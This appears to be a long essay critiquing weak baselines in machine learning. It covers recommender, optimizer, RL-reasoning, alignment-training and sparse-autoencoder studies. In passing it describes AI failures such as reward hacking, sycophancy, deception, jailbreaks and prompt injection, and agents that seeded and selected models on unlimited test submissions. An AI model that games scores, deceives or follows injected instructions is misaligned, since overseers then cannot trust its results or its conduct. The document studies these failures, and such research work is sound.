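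Some of the most damaging audits come from research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task. They could rerun the methods from only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, often did better than 6 of those 7.

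On one dataset, from the review site Epinions, the best method recommended the most popular items to everybody. The item each user had chosen was among its top five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. The paper that introduced the network hadn't included the popularity method in its comparison. The network did beat all the personalised baselines, so a team that tested only those would have reported a clear win.

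A larger version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers, of which 12 could be rerun. Simple, long-known methods beat 8 of the 12 networks. When the auditors added older machine learning methods, such as linear models, to the baselines, only one network was clearly better than all of them, and only on one dataset.

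Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues think part of the problem is that researchers compare neural networks only with other neural networks. If the first network performs worse than a simple method that nobody tested, the next can improve on the first and still be worse than the simple method. A series of papers can report improvements this way without any of their networks matching the simple method.

The larger audit also tuned its methods unevenly. The auditors tried 50 settings for each baseline but, with one exception, ran the networks with their inventors' published settings. They consider this appropriate because the inventors had chosen those settings for the same data. Still, the auditors may have searched more thoroughly than the inventors did.

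The studies also compared each network with several baselines. The larger study had 13, and the best of 13 test scores is partly luck, for the same reason that the best of 13 runs is. This matters little where the baseline won easily, but it's a reason not to read much into a network's narrow losses. We also don't know how the methods in the 14 papers that the auditors couldn't rerun would have done.

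### Do the published improvements add up?

An easier way to check a field for weak baselines is to look at its published scores over time. If ten papers in a row each improve on the best existing method by 2%, the last should score about 22% higher than the method they started from (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If the last paper's score is no higher than the first's, most of the papers can't have compared against the best existing method.

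Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues recount that Armstrong and colleagues similarly found in 2009 that, despite the many papers on document search, the reported improvements "don't add up".

A flat trend doesn't show which papers had weak baselines, and it can also arise without them. Two methods may fix the same errors, in which case using both gains no more than using one.

A rising trend in published results can also overstate progress. In metric learning, published accuracy rose steeply from 2006 to 2019, but when Musgrave and colleagues reran the methods, accuracy barely rose. The published trend reflected low baseline scores, better pretrained networks and choosing settings on the test set, as well as any real improvement.

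Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite Lin, who complained that papers on neural methods for document search often compared them only with weak baselines. Lin still accepted that transformers had brought real progress on some search tasks.

### Testing a method under somebody else's conditions

Even when the baselines are strong and well tuned, a method's inventors usually choose the data and the measure of success. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. For each of two tasks in biology, they took two methods, reproduced each paper's results, then tested each method with the other paper's data, competitors and measures.

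Three of the four methods did worse under the other paper's conditions. One, SFMEB, looks for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. It ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its own paper's simulations, but last in 17 of 24 in the other paper's.

The data usually made more difference than the choice of competitors. The most striking case is PINSPlus, a method for sorting cancer patients into subtypes. In its inventors' tests, it found groups of patients with significantly different survival in 25 of 34 cancers, far more than its competitors did. The rival paper used its own versions of the data for ten of the same cancers, and there PINSPlus was among the three worst methods on this measure, although its inventors had reported success on nine of the ten. Nießl and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the two teams had cleaned and filtered the data.

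The fourth method, NEMO, still beat its competitors under the other paper's conditions. Its inventors had added it to a comparison they'd already published, so they had settled most of the comparison's design before they had a new method to promote. That may be why NEMO's advantage persisted, but one case isn't enough to show it.

Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the inventors had picked favourable conditions. They also warn that four methods are too few to say anything about research in general. They could include only four because so few papers came with code that reproduced the published results. If teams that share such code are also more careful than average, other papers might do worse.

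One of their errors worked against the new method. The code behind SFMEB's results sometimes reported 1 minus the correct AUC, but only for competing methods, and this made them look better than they were. SFMEB's lead in its own paper's experiments was therefore larger than reported.

Nießl and colleagues' earlier study on predicting cancer patients' survival shows how much a ranking of methods can change without any new experiments. They considered options that combine into 288 defensible analyses of the same results. Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one analysis, and another four got as high as second. Ten ranked last or tied for last in at least one. Even a method that ignores all information about the individual patient could rank third.

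The rankings weren't arbitrary, though. A simple model that used only clinical information, such as a doctor would have, came first or second in about half of the analyses. The choice of performance measure and datasets accounted for most of the variation in the rankings. If researchers fix both before they see any results, they lose most of their freedom to choose which method wins.

### Re-tests of recent language-model research

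Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that researchers' choice of baselines has improved little, if at all, since the older audits.

Wen and colleagues found that new optimizers lost much of their published lead over AdamW once AdamW was well tuned. The team tuned one setting at a time for every optimizer, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedups were small and no longer produced better models on practical tests. After the longest training runs, the average score on ten benchmarks was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, one of the best alternatives.

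Wen and colleagues say the claim closest to their own measurements was a speedup of 1.4 for an optimizer called Soap, whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately for the comparison. But tuning the baseline isn't always enough. The inventors of Sophia had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, and they reported a speedup of 2. Their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the learning rate that AdamW could use. In Wen and colleagues' setup, which fully shuffled the data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

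Research on reasoning has had similar problems. In early 2025, many teams used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to make small open models better at maths. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models on the same software and hardware, with suitable settings for each.

One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and changing the computer could move a score by up to 8 points. A team that ran its model once and compared the result with another team's published score could easily have mistaken this variation for a large improvement.

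Several teams had started from the same model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs in the re-test. Open-RS1's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but their model averaged 28.9% in the re-test. Judging by the spread of the runs, the 0.2-point difference is uncertain by about 5 points either way. This rules out a 10-point gain on these problems, but not a gain of 3 or 4 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues say that a method gave no significant improvement, it may still have given a small one.

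At least one of the gains was real. DeepScaleR, which was built from the same starting model, scored 37.0% on AIME'24. On AIME'25 it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the starting model.

For another group of models, the result depended on the choice of baseline. A reinforcement learning method called Oat-Zero raised a maths model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%, which is a large and statistically clear gain. But the model's developer had already released an instruction-tuned version that scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, another reinforcement learning method, did beat the corresponding instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests.

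Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models gave large and consistent gains. The comparison with reinforcement learning isn't fair, because a larger model's solutions contain information that a reward for correct answers doesn't. But when a user has access to such solutions, the strongest honest baseline should include fine-tuning on them.

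Later in 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined the seven reinforcement learning papers mentioned earlier. Some of the seven had surprising results, including improvements from rewards unrelated to the right answer. One reported that random rewards raised a model's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, from about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model without that training. If the final score and the higher baseline are both right, random rewards added about 6 points, and most of the reported gain came from testing the untrained model badly.

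However, Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning any tests. A reader objected to this in the comments on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the version of their post on the forum LessWrong. A better test procedure might raise every score by 15 points, including the score after training, so the gain would still be 21 points. Somebody would have to test both models in the same way to settle the matter.

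The auditors agreed that this would be ideal but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader then concluded that the seven papers "provide insufficient evidence to be confident in their conclusions". That is a weaker charge than saying the conclusions are wrong, and it seems about right. The higher baseline is fairly secure, since two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% for the same model. Those measurements matter because Prabhu also co-wrote the study that supplied the 64.3%.

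A better baseline doesn't help if the test no longer distinguishes good methods from mediocre ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained some models on a benchmark's training questions and others on its test questions. Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage, though it is cheating and should have given a huge one. If cheating barely improves the score, the benchmark has little room to show that one honest method is better than another.

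### How far to trust the audits

Auditors tend to choose fields they already suspect. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for instance, began with published warnings that neural recommenders might not be as good as people thought. They collected papers systematically, which kept them from picking the worst ones but couldn't make the field typical of machine learning. An audit that found nothing wrong would also be harder to publish. So the 79% from fluid physics and the 11 of 12 from recommender systems are good evidence about those fields, but neither is an estimate for machine learning as a whole.

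Auditors also decide what counts as a strong rival, and careful ones can disagree. Semenov and colleagues published a comparison of optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues. Both teams found that some alternatives beat AdamW, but Wen's team ranked Muon above an optimizer called Mars, while Semenov's team reversed that order.

Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights. They used at least 400,000 tokens (word pieces) per batch, while the other team did most of its tuning with 100,000 or fewer. Each team chose a batch size that suited its hardware. Both audits could therefore be right, since a user with a few processors might need a different baseline from a user with a hundred.

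In the audits, strengthening the baseline shrank the gain in field after field, often by more than half, but whether the new method still beat the baseline varied a lot. Most of the neural recommenders had no advantage left, while some of the fluid solvers kept a sevenfold one. You can't correct published gains by a standard amount, because the right correction could be anything from almost nothing to more than the whole gain.

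None of these audits sampled alignment papers, so their percentages don't directly apply to alignment research. Whether alignment research has the same problem depends partly on what caused it elsewhere. McGreivy and Hakim blame the use of inefficient solvers largely on machine learning researchers' unfamiliarity with numerical analysis. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation in alignment, where the strongest baseline may be a prompt that the same team could write in an afternoon.

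They blame unequal comparisons and missing negative results mostly on researchers' freedom to make many choices, combined with a preference for positive results. Alignment researchers have the same freedom, since they usually choose their own tests, competing methods and settings.

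## How do alignment papers choose what to compare against?

A method can show a large gain over the untreated model by changing it in an unwanted way. Chen and colleagues had AI agents train a small model, Phi-4-mini, to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into helping with harmful requests. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing more requests of every kind, so the researchers rejected any method that made it refuse too many harmless ones. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the headroom and the accepted ones closed 43.1%. The rejected methods would therefore have looked better if the researchers had considered only the gain over the untreated model.

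A plain prompt is often a more useful comparison, because many users would try one first. But a hastily written prompt can make prompting look weaker than it is, just as default settings did for the LSTM and AdamW. Some authors also run ablations, which compare a method with altered versions of itself and leave out other kinds of methods.

### Prompting as the method to beat

Anthropic's early alignment research used a simple prompt as a baseline. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first asked how helpful, honest and harmless a prompt alone could make a model. Two of the authors wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The model received these before the user's message. They wrote the prompt before they had built any tests, and didn't optimise it.

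The prompt raised scores on about 200 questions that asked the model to choose the better of two responses, and it reduced toxic language. It also helped on questions about harm, although none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code and larger ones wrote slightly better code. Askell and colleagues wanted to use complex techniques, such as training on human feedback, only when no easier method would work. That is a good reason to include a prompt among the baselines for any new training method.

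Still, the 14-conversation prompt that Askell and colleagues used was a first draft, and so a weak baseline. They found that a prompt made of examples from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, raised scores on that test much more. That prompt might not be an honest baseline either, because a new method may not have the advantage of examples from the test. But the result shows how much a prompt's content can matter.

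In one experiment, the untreated model was so bad at conversation that almost any method would have looked good next to it. Askell and colleagues paid people to talk to pairs of models and choose the better reply. They left out models with no prompt, because these would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation, and used a prompt with a single example conversation as the baseline instead.

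### Nine agents against four tuned methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, has a much stronger set of baselines. Jiaxin Wen (not the Wen of the optimizer study), Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem Burns and colleagues had posed, which was to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Both models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

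Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training the student on all the teacher's labels
- training it only on labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which relies on the student's own judgments
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The researchers also tried a prompt that Anthropic had already optimised for models of this kind. The best of the four tuned methods reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, and their best method reached 0.97.

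The baselines came from several families and the authors tuned them by hand, which is more than many of the audited papers in other fields did. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, while the two authors worked for 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days. The agents also started with the authors' baseline code and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

Those unlimited submissions make the 0.97 less reliable. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the submissions turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version that scored best and used it to train the next generation of models.

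Luck is still unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The researchers also tried the best method on maths and coding tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the method itself. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still double that of the best tuned baseline. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from new ideas. One of the agents' methods trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This is a small change to one of the four baselines, yet it scored 0.68, about three times as much as the best of them. So the old methods may have had more room for improvement than two people could find in a week, although choosing methods by their test scores may also have raised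 the 0.68. Another method, which scored 0.93, trains sixteen copies of the student and combines their answers. To know whether its other parts help, you would have to compare it with an old method that also uses sixteen copies.

Wen and colleagues write in their summary that the agents "outperform human researchers". Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that agents with 800 hours and unlimited scoring found better methods than two authors got by tuning four old ones for a week. Those two weren't trying to invent a method, so their score doesn't show how well people would do at the agents' task.

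Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The idea was the agents' most effective method according to Anthropic's announcement, but one that had scored 0.78 according to the technical post. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and the researchers suspect that they measured Sonnet's preferences too crudely. If the technical post is right, this result is only weak evidence against the method that scored 0.97. But the study gives no evidence that a high PGR on a small model leads to a better model in production.

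### An untrained model and thirty human ideas

The August study by Chen and colleagues makes several comparisons that support different claims. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures. With the untrained model as the zero point, the best methods closed between 26% of the headroom, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

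For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then had another AI model play a user in adversarial conversations and rated the worst behaviour in each. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case. Together, these results are good evidence that the methods reduce the failures.

Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, also fell for all ten of the reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study checked for lost capability, but a method usually failed the check only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. A prompt might have reduced some failures by less while doing less damage, but the researchers didn't report results for one.

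For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of work on technical AI safety. The researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. Chen's team implemented the ideas, trained each one with three random seeds and scored the results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It closed 67% of the headroom on jailbreaks, against 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, against 12%.

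Chen and colleagues present the result only as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and picking the best of roughly 150 methods biases the agents' number upwards.

Being unable to revise was an especially large disadvantage under the scoring rule. A method's score is the geometric mean of the headroom it closes on three to five benchmarks, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An idea that closes 60% of the headroom on two benchmarks but slightly lowers the score on a third gets zero, while one that closes 20% on all three gets 20%. An agent could see which benchmark had gone wrong and try to fix its method, but a human researcher couldn't.

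The humans also look better on timing than on final scores. On jailbreaks, the agents needed 14.5 hours to pass the best of seven human ideas. They proposed 152 methods in a run of at most 48 hours, so at an even pace they would have tried about 45 by then. The best human idea was therefore probably better than dozens of the agents' methods, even though the agents could test their methods and the humans had never tested their ideas. Across all seven failures, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea.

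For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when someone asks plainly. They differ mainly in their refinements. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both results suggest that repeated testing mattered more than the starting idea.

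Picking the best method may not have mattered much either. For two failures, the researchers tested methods from different parts of the ranking in the adversarial conversations, which were rated from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the mid-ranked method improved on the untrained model about as much as the top-ranked one did, though four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern.

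The study's best comparison with an existing kind of training is in an appendix. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search but allowed only supervised fine-tuning. The agents again proposed at least 150 methods, and the best closed 6.0% of the headroom, compared with 26.4% without that restriction. When the agents could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a version of itself, their best method closed 18.7%.

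Fine-tuning had a large tuning budget and still performed worse. However, each search ran only once. In a related experiment, repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than the six-to-nine-point differences the researchers were trying to measure. The gap between 18.7% and 26.4% is therefore doubtful, but a 20-point gap is harder to dismiss.

Finally, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, a demanding baseline because it had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

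The claim here is that the solution needs little data. It used only about 2,400 training examples, which Chen and colleagues describe as two to three orders of magnitude less than published training recipes use, but those recipes are for other organisations' models. The agent also optimised directly for the audit that produced both scores, and the ten failures are only part of what production training has to deal with.

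### Comparisons with a close rival

Some papers compare a new method with the most similar existing one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop irrelevant text from changing a model's answers. They wrote each question in two versions, one plain and one with a distraction, such as the user's wrong opinion. Their new method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model so that its activations on the distracting version match those on the plain one. They compared ACT with the most similar earlier method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to write the same answer to both versions.

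Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method on separate validation data. ACT, their new method, reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT but was worse at stopping jailbreaks. They reported this in their abstract and suggested that developers could use BCT to simplify their training. If they had compared ACT only with untreated models, it would have looked like a clear success.

They also included DPO, whose ranking depended on the model. It was extremely effective against sycophancy on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they tried, but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable. A team that tested only one of those models could easily have misjudged DPO's strength as a baseline.

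Irpan and colleagues' remaining baseline was supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. They used it to show the harm that stale training data can do. The baseline suits that purpose, but it doesn't show that consistency training beats fine-tuning in general, since BCT is itself supervised fine-tuning on fresh answers from the model being trained.

A competing method sometimes needs to be fixed before a comparison with it is fair. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to train on flawed data without making the model worse in general. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as one telling the model that it is malicious and evil. The model then rarely shows the trait without the instruction. But after training on insecure code, models behaved badly again when researchers told them they were evil, and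 to some degree even when told that they write secure code.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative that uses adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, and aims for fewer surprises of this kind. The paper reports that the rival method's prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait, perhaps because the models refused. Earlier research had found that prompts which bring out a trait more strongly also tend to suppress it better after training, so the team behind the adapters generated ten rephrasings of one prompt and kept the best, which told the model to play a villainous advisor.

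Some of their other tests use traits that prompts can barely bring out. A win on those tests would show that adapters can bring out such traits, but not that they outperform prompts on traits that prompts can bring out.

The table lists six comparisons from these papers, each with a stronger rival that someone could still try.

| Claim | Strongest baseline | Tuning of the baseline | Stronger rival to try |
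|---|---|---|---|
| Agents find better weak-to-strong methods (Wen and colleagues) | Best of four earlier methods | Two people for seven days | The same four after an 800-hour search |
| Training reduces ten failures (Chen and colleagues) | Untrained model | None | A careful prompt |
| Agents' methods beat researchers' ideas (Chen and colleagues) | Best human idea for each failure | None after the first attempt | Human ideas after several revisions |
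| Other objectives beat SFT on sycophancy (Chen and colleagues) | SFT | At least 150 methods | A search limited to preference optimisation |
| ACT reduces sycophancy and jailbreaks (Irpan and colleagues) | BCT | Learning rate | Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful activations |
| Adapters suppress unwanted traits (*Inoculation Adapters*) | Inoculation prompting | Best of ten rephrasings in some tests | Prompts from a longer search |

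A single paper can contain both strong and weak comparisons. Chen and colleagues gave fine-tuning at least 150 attempts and each human idea one attempt, so a reader has to check which baseline belongs to which claim. Four papers are too few to show how common each choice is, and all four are about training, so they don't cover probes that monitor a model or changes to its pretraining data.

Irpan and colleagues describe circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, but don't test them because these methods need labelled examples or a more complicated training process. Consistency training needs neither. The strongest honest baseline doesn't have to include a method that uses extra labels, but a developer who already has the labels would still want to know which method works better.

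### Why researchers leave out strong rivals

Part of the reason is that alignment is hard to measure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast alignment research with capabilities research, where a team can usually train a model, test it and quickly see whether it improved. Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models.

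Different teams choose different substitutes, so a competing method often has no published score on a new test and someone has to rerun it. Chen and colleagues even used different models for different failures, looking for the one with the most room to improve, because a model that already behaves well leaves little improvement to measure. This is a sensible way to test whether a method works, but it makes scores from older papers little help for comparison.

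Comparing methods is easier when researchers use the same test. Irpan and colleagues took their sycophancy data and set-up from the paper that introduced BCT, the closest rival to their own method, so BCT was a ready baseline. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) uses the same sycophancy setting.

Limited computing power also restricts what researchers can try. In Chen and colleagues' largest experiments on open models, twelve agents each used eight H100 processors for seven days, or about 16,000 processor-hours for one target model. Running the same search for a single rival method would double that total. In their main experiments, a half-hour training limit meant that the agents rarely tried reinforcement learning. The limit applied to every method, but it excluded options that a developer with more computing power might prefer.

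Researchers also have reasons to prefer a new method to a well-tuned old one. Trosten complains that reviewers reject simple methods for lack of novelty, which is as true in alignment as in other machine learning. Yet novelty is a poor guide to whether a method works. Chen and colleagues ran two searches, one for power seeking and one for sycophancy, in which an AI judge accepted only methods it found surprising. In the adversarial conversations, the method for power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary search, but the method for sycophancy was worse.

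Much alignment research also appears first on blogs and preprint sites, where readers see the results before any referee can ask for a missing baseline. Mistakes can also go uncaught, and the two accounts of the April study still disagree about which method was applied to Claude Sonnet 4. But quick publication has advantages. Wen and colleagues released their data, baselines and the agents' environment, so anyone who thinks they left out a strong baseline can test it.

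Large machine learning conferences generally don't expect authors to compare their method with work that came out shortly before the submission deadline. This is fair to authors, who can't repeat months of experiments for a paper that appeared last week, but the newest work may include the strongest baseline. Opinions about a baseline can also change quickly. Irpan and colleagues recommended BCT, a form of consistency training, in October 2025. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* notes that by June 2026 Africa and Mani had shown that consistency training can make a model's existing misalignment worse.

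## What happened when interpretability methods met stronger baselines?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case of researchers testing an interpretability method against strong baselines. An SAE's encoder turns a model's activations into feature values. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature and rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Researchers train the encoder and decoder together so that the rebuilt activations come close to the originals.

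To build a probe from an SAE, researchers run the model on labelled texts, such as headlines that did or didn't make the front page. They encode the activations with the SAE, keep the few features whose average values differ most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier on those features. An ordinary probe uses the thousands of raw activations instead.

Researchers steer a model with an SAE by adding the decoder direction of a concept's feature to the model's activations, instead of a direction computed from labelled texts.

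Researchers had good reasons to expect SAEs to help. A probe with thousands of inputs and only a few dozen examples can easily fit chance patterns in those examples. If an SAE has already sorted the activations into meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses only sixteen of them has fewer chance patterns to fit. For steering, one SAE offers thousands of directions without anyone collecting examples for each concept. But an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so its features can lack information that a probe on the raw activations would use.

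### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the probing part of this hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks ranged from judging whether a named athlete plays basketball to judging whether one sentence logically follows from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

The baselines were five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten settings to choose from. Kantamneni and colleagues then asked what a user would gain from having SAE probes as well. They called the test a "quiver of arrows", and for each task it works like this:

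1. Train all the baselines and choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
2. Measure the chosen baseline's AUC on the held-out test.
3. Add the SAE probes to the pool, choose again on the validation data, and measure the new choice on the held-out test.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both validation and test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. A user who has both will choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on test than with the baseline. If the probe had scored 0.89 on validation, the user would have kept the baseline and the difference would be zero. This comparison therefore counts both the harm from choosing an SAE probe that only looked better on validation and the benefit from choosing one that is better.

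With plenty of data and balanced classes, SAE probes had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Scores on the other 99 tasks didn't change, so on those 14 the SAE probes must have done slightly worse on average than the baselines they replaced.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to lose under these easy conditions, so they also tried four harder ones. In one, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, and in another, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In both, SAE probes did best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but again with no meaningful average gain.

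The other two conditions were data with up to half the labels flipped and test data that differed from the training data. The quiver test doesn't work here because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with logistic regression instead. The SAE probe was no better with flipped labels and often worse when the test data differed. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded mainly to the English phrase.

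The baselines used five kinds of classifier while the SAE probes used only logistic regression, which looks like the unequal tuning that misled other fields. This isn't a problem for a user deciding whether to add SAEs, because all five classifiers are already available and leaving out four would have made the baseline weak. But testing whether SAE features are better inputs than activations would require using the same classifiers on both, since boosted trees might have performed better than logistic regression on the SAE features.

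The direct comparison partly answers this. Logistic regression on raw activations, without the other four methods, beat the SAE probes on average in every condition. The SAE probes also varied somewhat, using three SAE sizes and either 16 or 128 features per probe. Two smaller choices roughly offset each other. The team used test scores to narrow down the SAEs, which favoured SAEs, but picked the model layer where the baselines did best.

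### A win that depended on the baseline

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the values at the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%.

But now only the SAE probes could use the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, by taking the highest value of each raw activation across all tokens. That works poorly because a single raw activation rarely represents anything on its own.

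Kantamneni and Engels revised their own earlier, more hopeful findings. They wrote on the Alignment Forum that they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing whenever they looked hard for a better baseline. At one point SAE probes seemed to win on very noisy datasets, but only because the comparison used the best test scores. When Kantamneni and Engels had to choose a probe using validation data, they couldn't reliably tell which one would win.

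### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to AI safety in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They built probes to detect whether a user's request was harmful, including when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for the number of words in a dangerous instruction.

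An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could fit the training data, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The team had predicted that a probe with few inputs would generalise better.

The team suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained new ones on chats and fine-tuned the old ones. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It lost about 0.05 AUC on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

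The baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best have tied it on this task. Smith and colleagues would have found a near-tie encouraging, but they didn't get one. But they also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe here, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

The linear probe also benefited from the SAE. The team found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed formatting differences like this before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might also have learned to detect question marks.

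After these results, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs. They wrote that their own experiment wouldn't have been enough to change direction, but that other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

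### Steering and detection in AxBench

AxBench reported the negative result for steering. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from a public list of SAE features that a language model had labelled, so every concept had a designated feature. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. For the methods that need labelled data, they had a language model write 144 examples per concept.

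For steering, the model answered ordinary requests while each method tried to work the concept in. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero mark scores zero. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. The table gives averages over the four model layers.

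| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (learned direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
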